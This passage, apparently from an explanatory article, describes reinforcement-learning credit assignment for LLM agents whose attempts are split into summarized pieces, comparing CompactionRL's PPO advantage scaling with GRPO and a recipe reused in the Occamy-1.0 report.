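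If every one of these pieces ends with the final reward, GAE treats early actions as much closer to the outcome than they were. CompactionRL therefore multiplies the advantages in each piece by $\lambda^N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens the agent wrote in later pieces. This gives the reward the right weight, but it also shrinks the credit for changes in value within an early piece, which ordinary GAE would count in full. Li, Hou and colleagues describe the correction as an approximation that keeps training efficient.

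*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* also gives split attempts as the reason the GLM team moved away from GRPO. But GRPO can still give every piece of a split attempt the advantage of the whole attempt, and other researchers have used it to train agents that summarize their context.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model with 35 billion parameters, describes a final training stage that also used PPO with a pretrained critic. The stage closely follows SAO and CompactionRL, including two critic updates per policy update and $\alpha=1.5$. This shows that developers outside Z.ai can use the recipe, but not that it beats GRPO for such a model. It hasn't been shown to beat GRPO for GLM-5.2 either, because Hou and colleagues' direct comparisons used a model with 30 billion parameters, one twenty-fifth the size of GLM-5.2.
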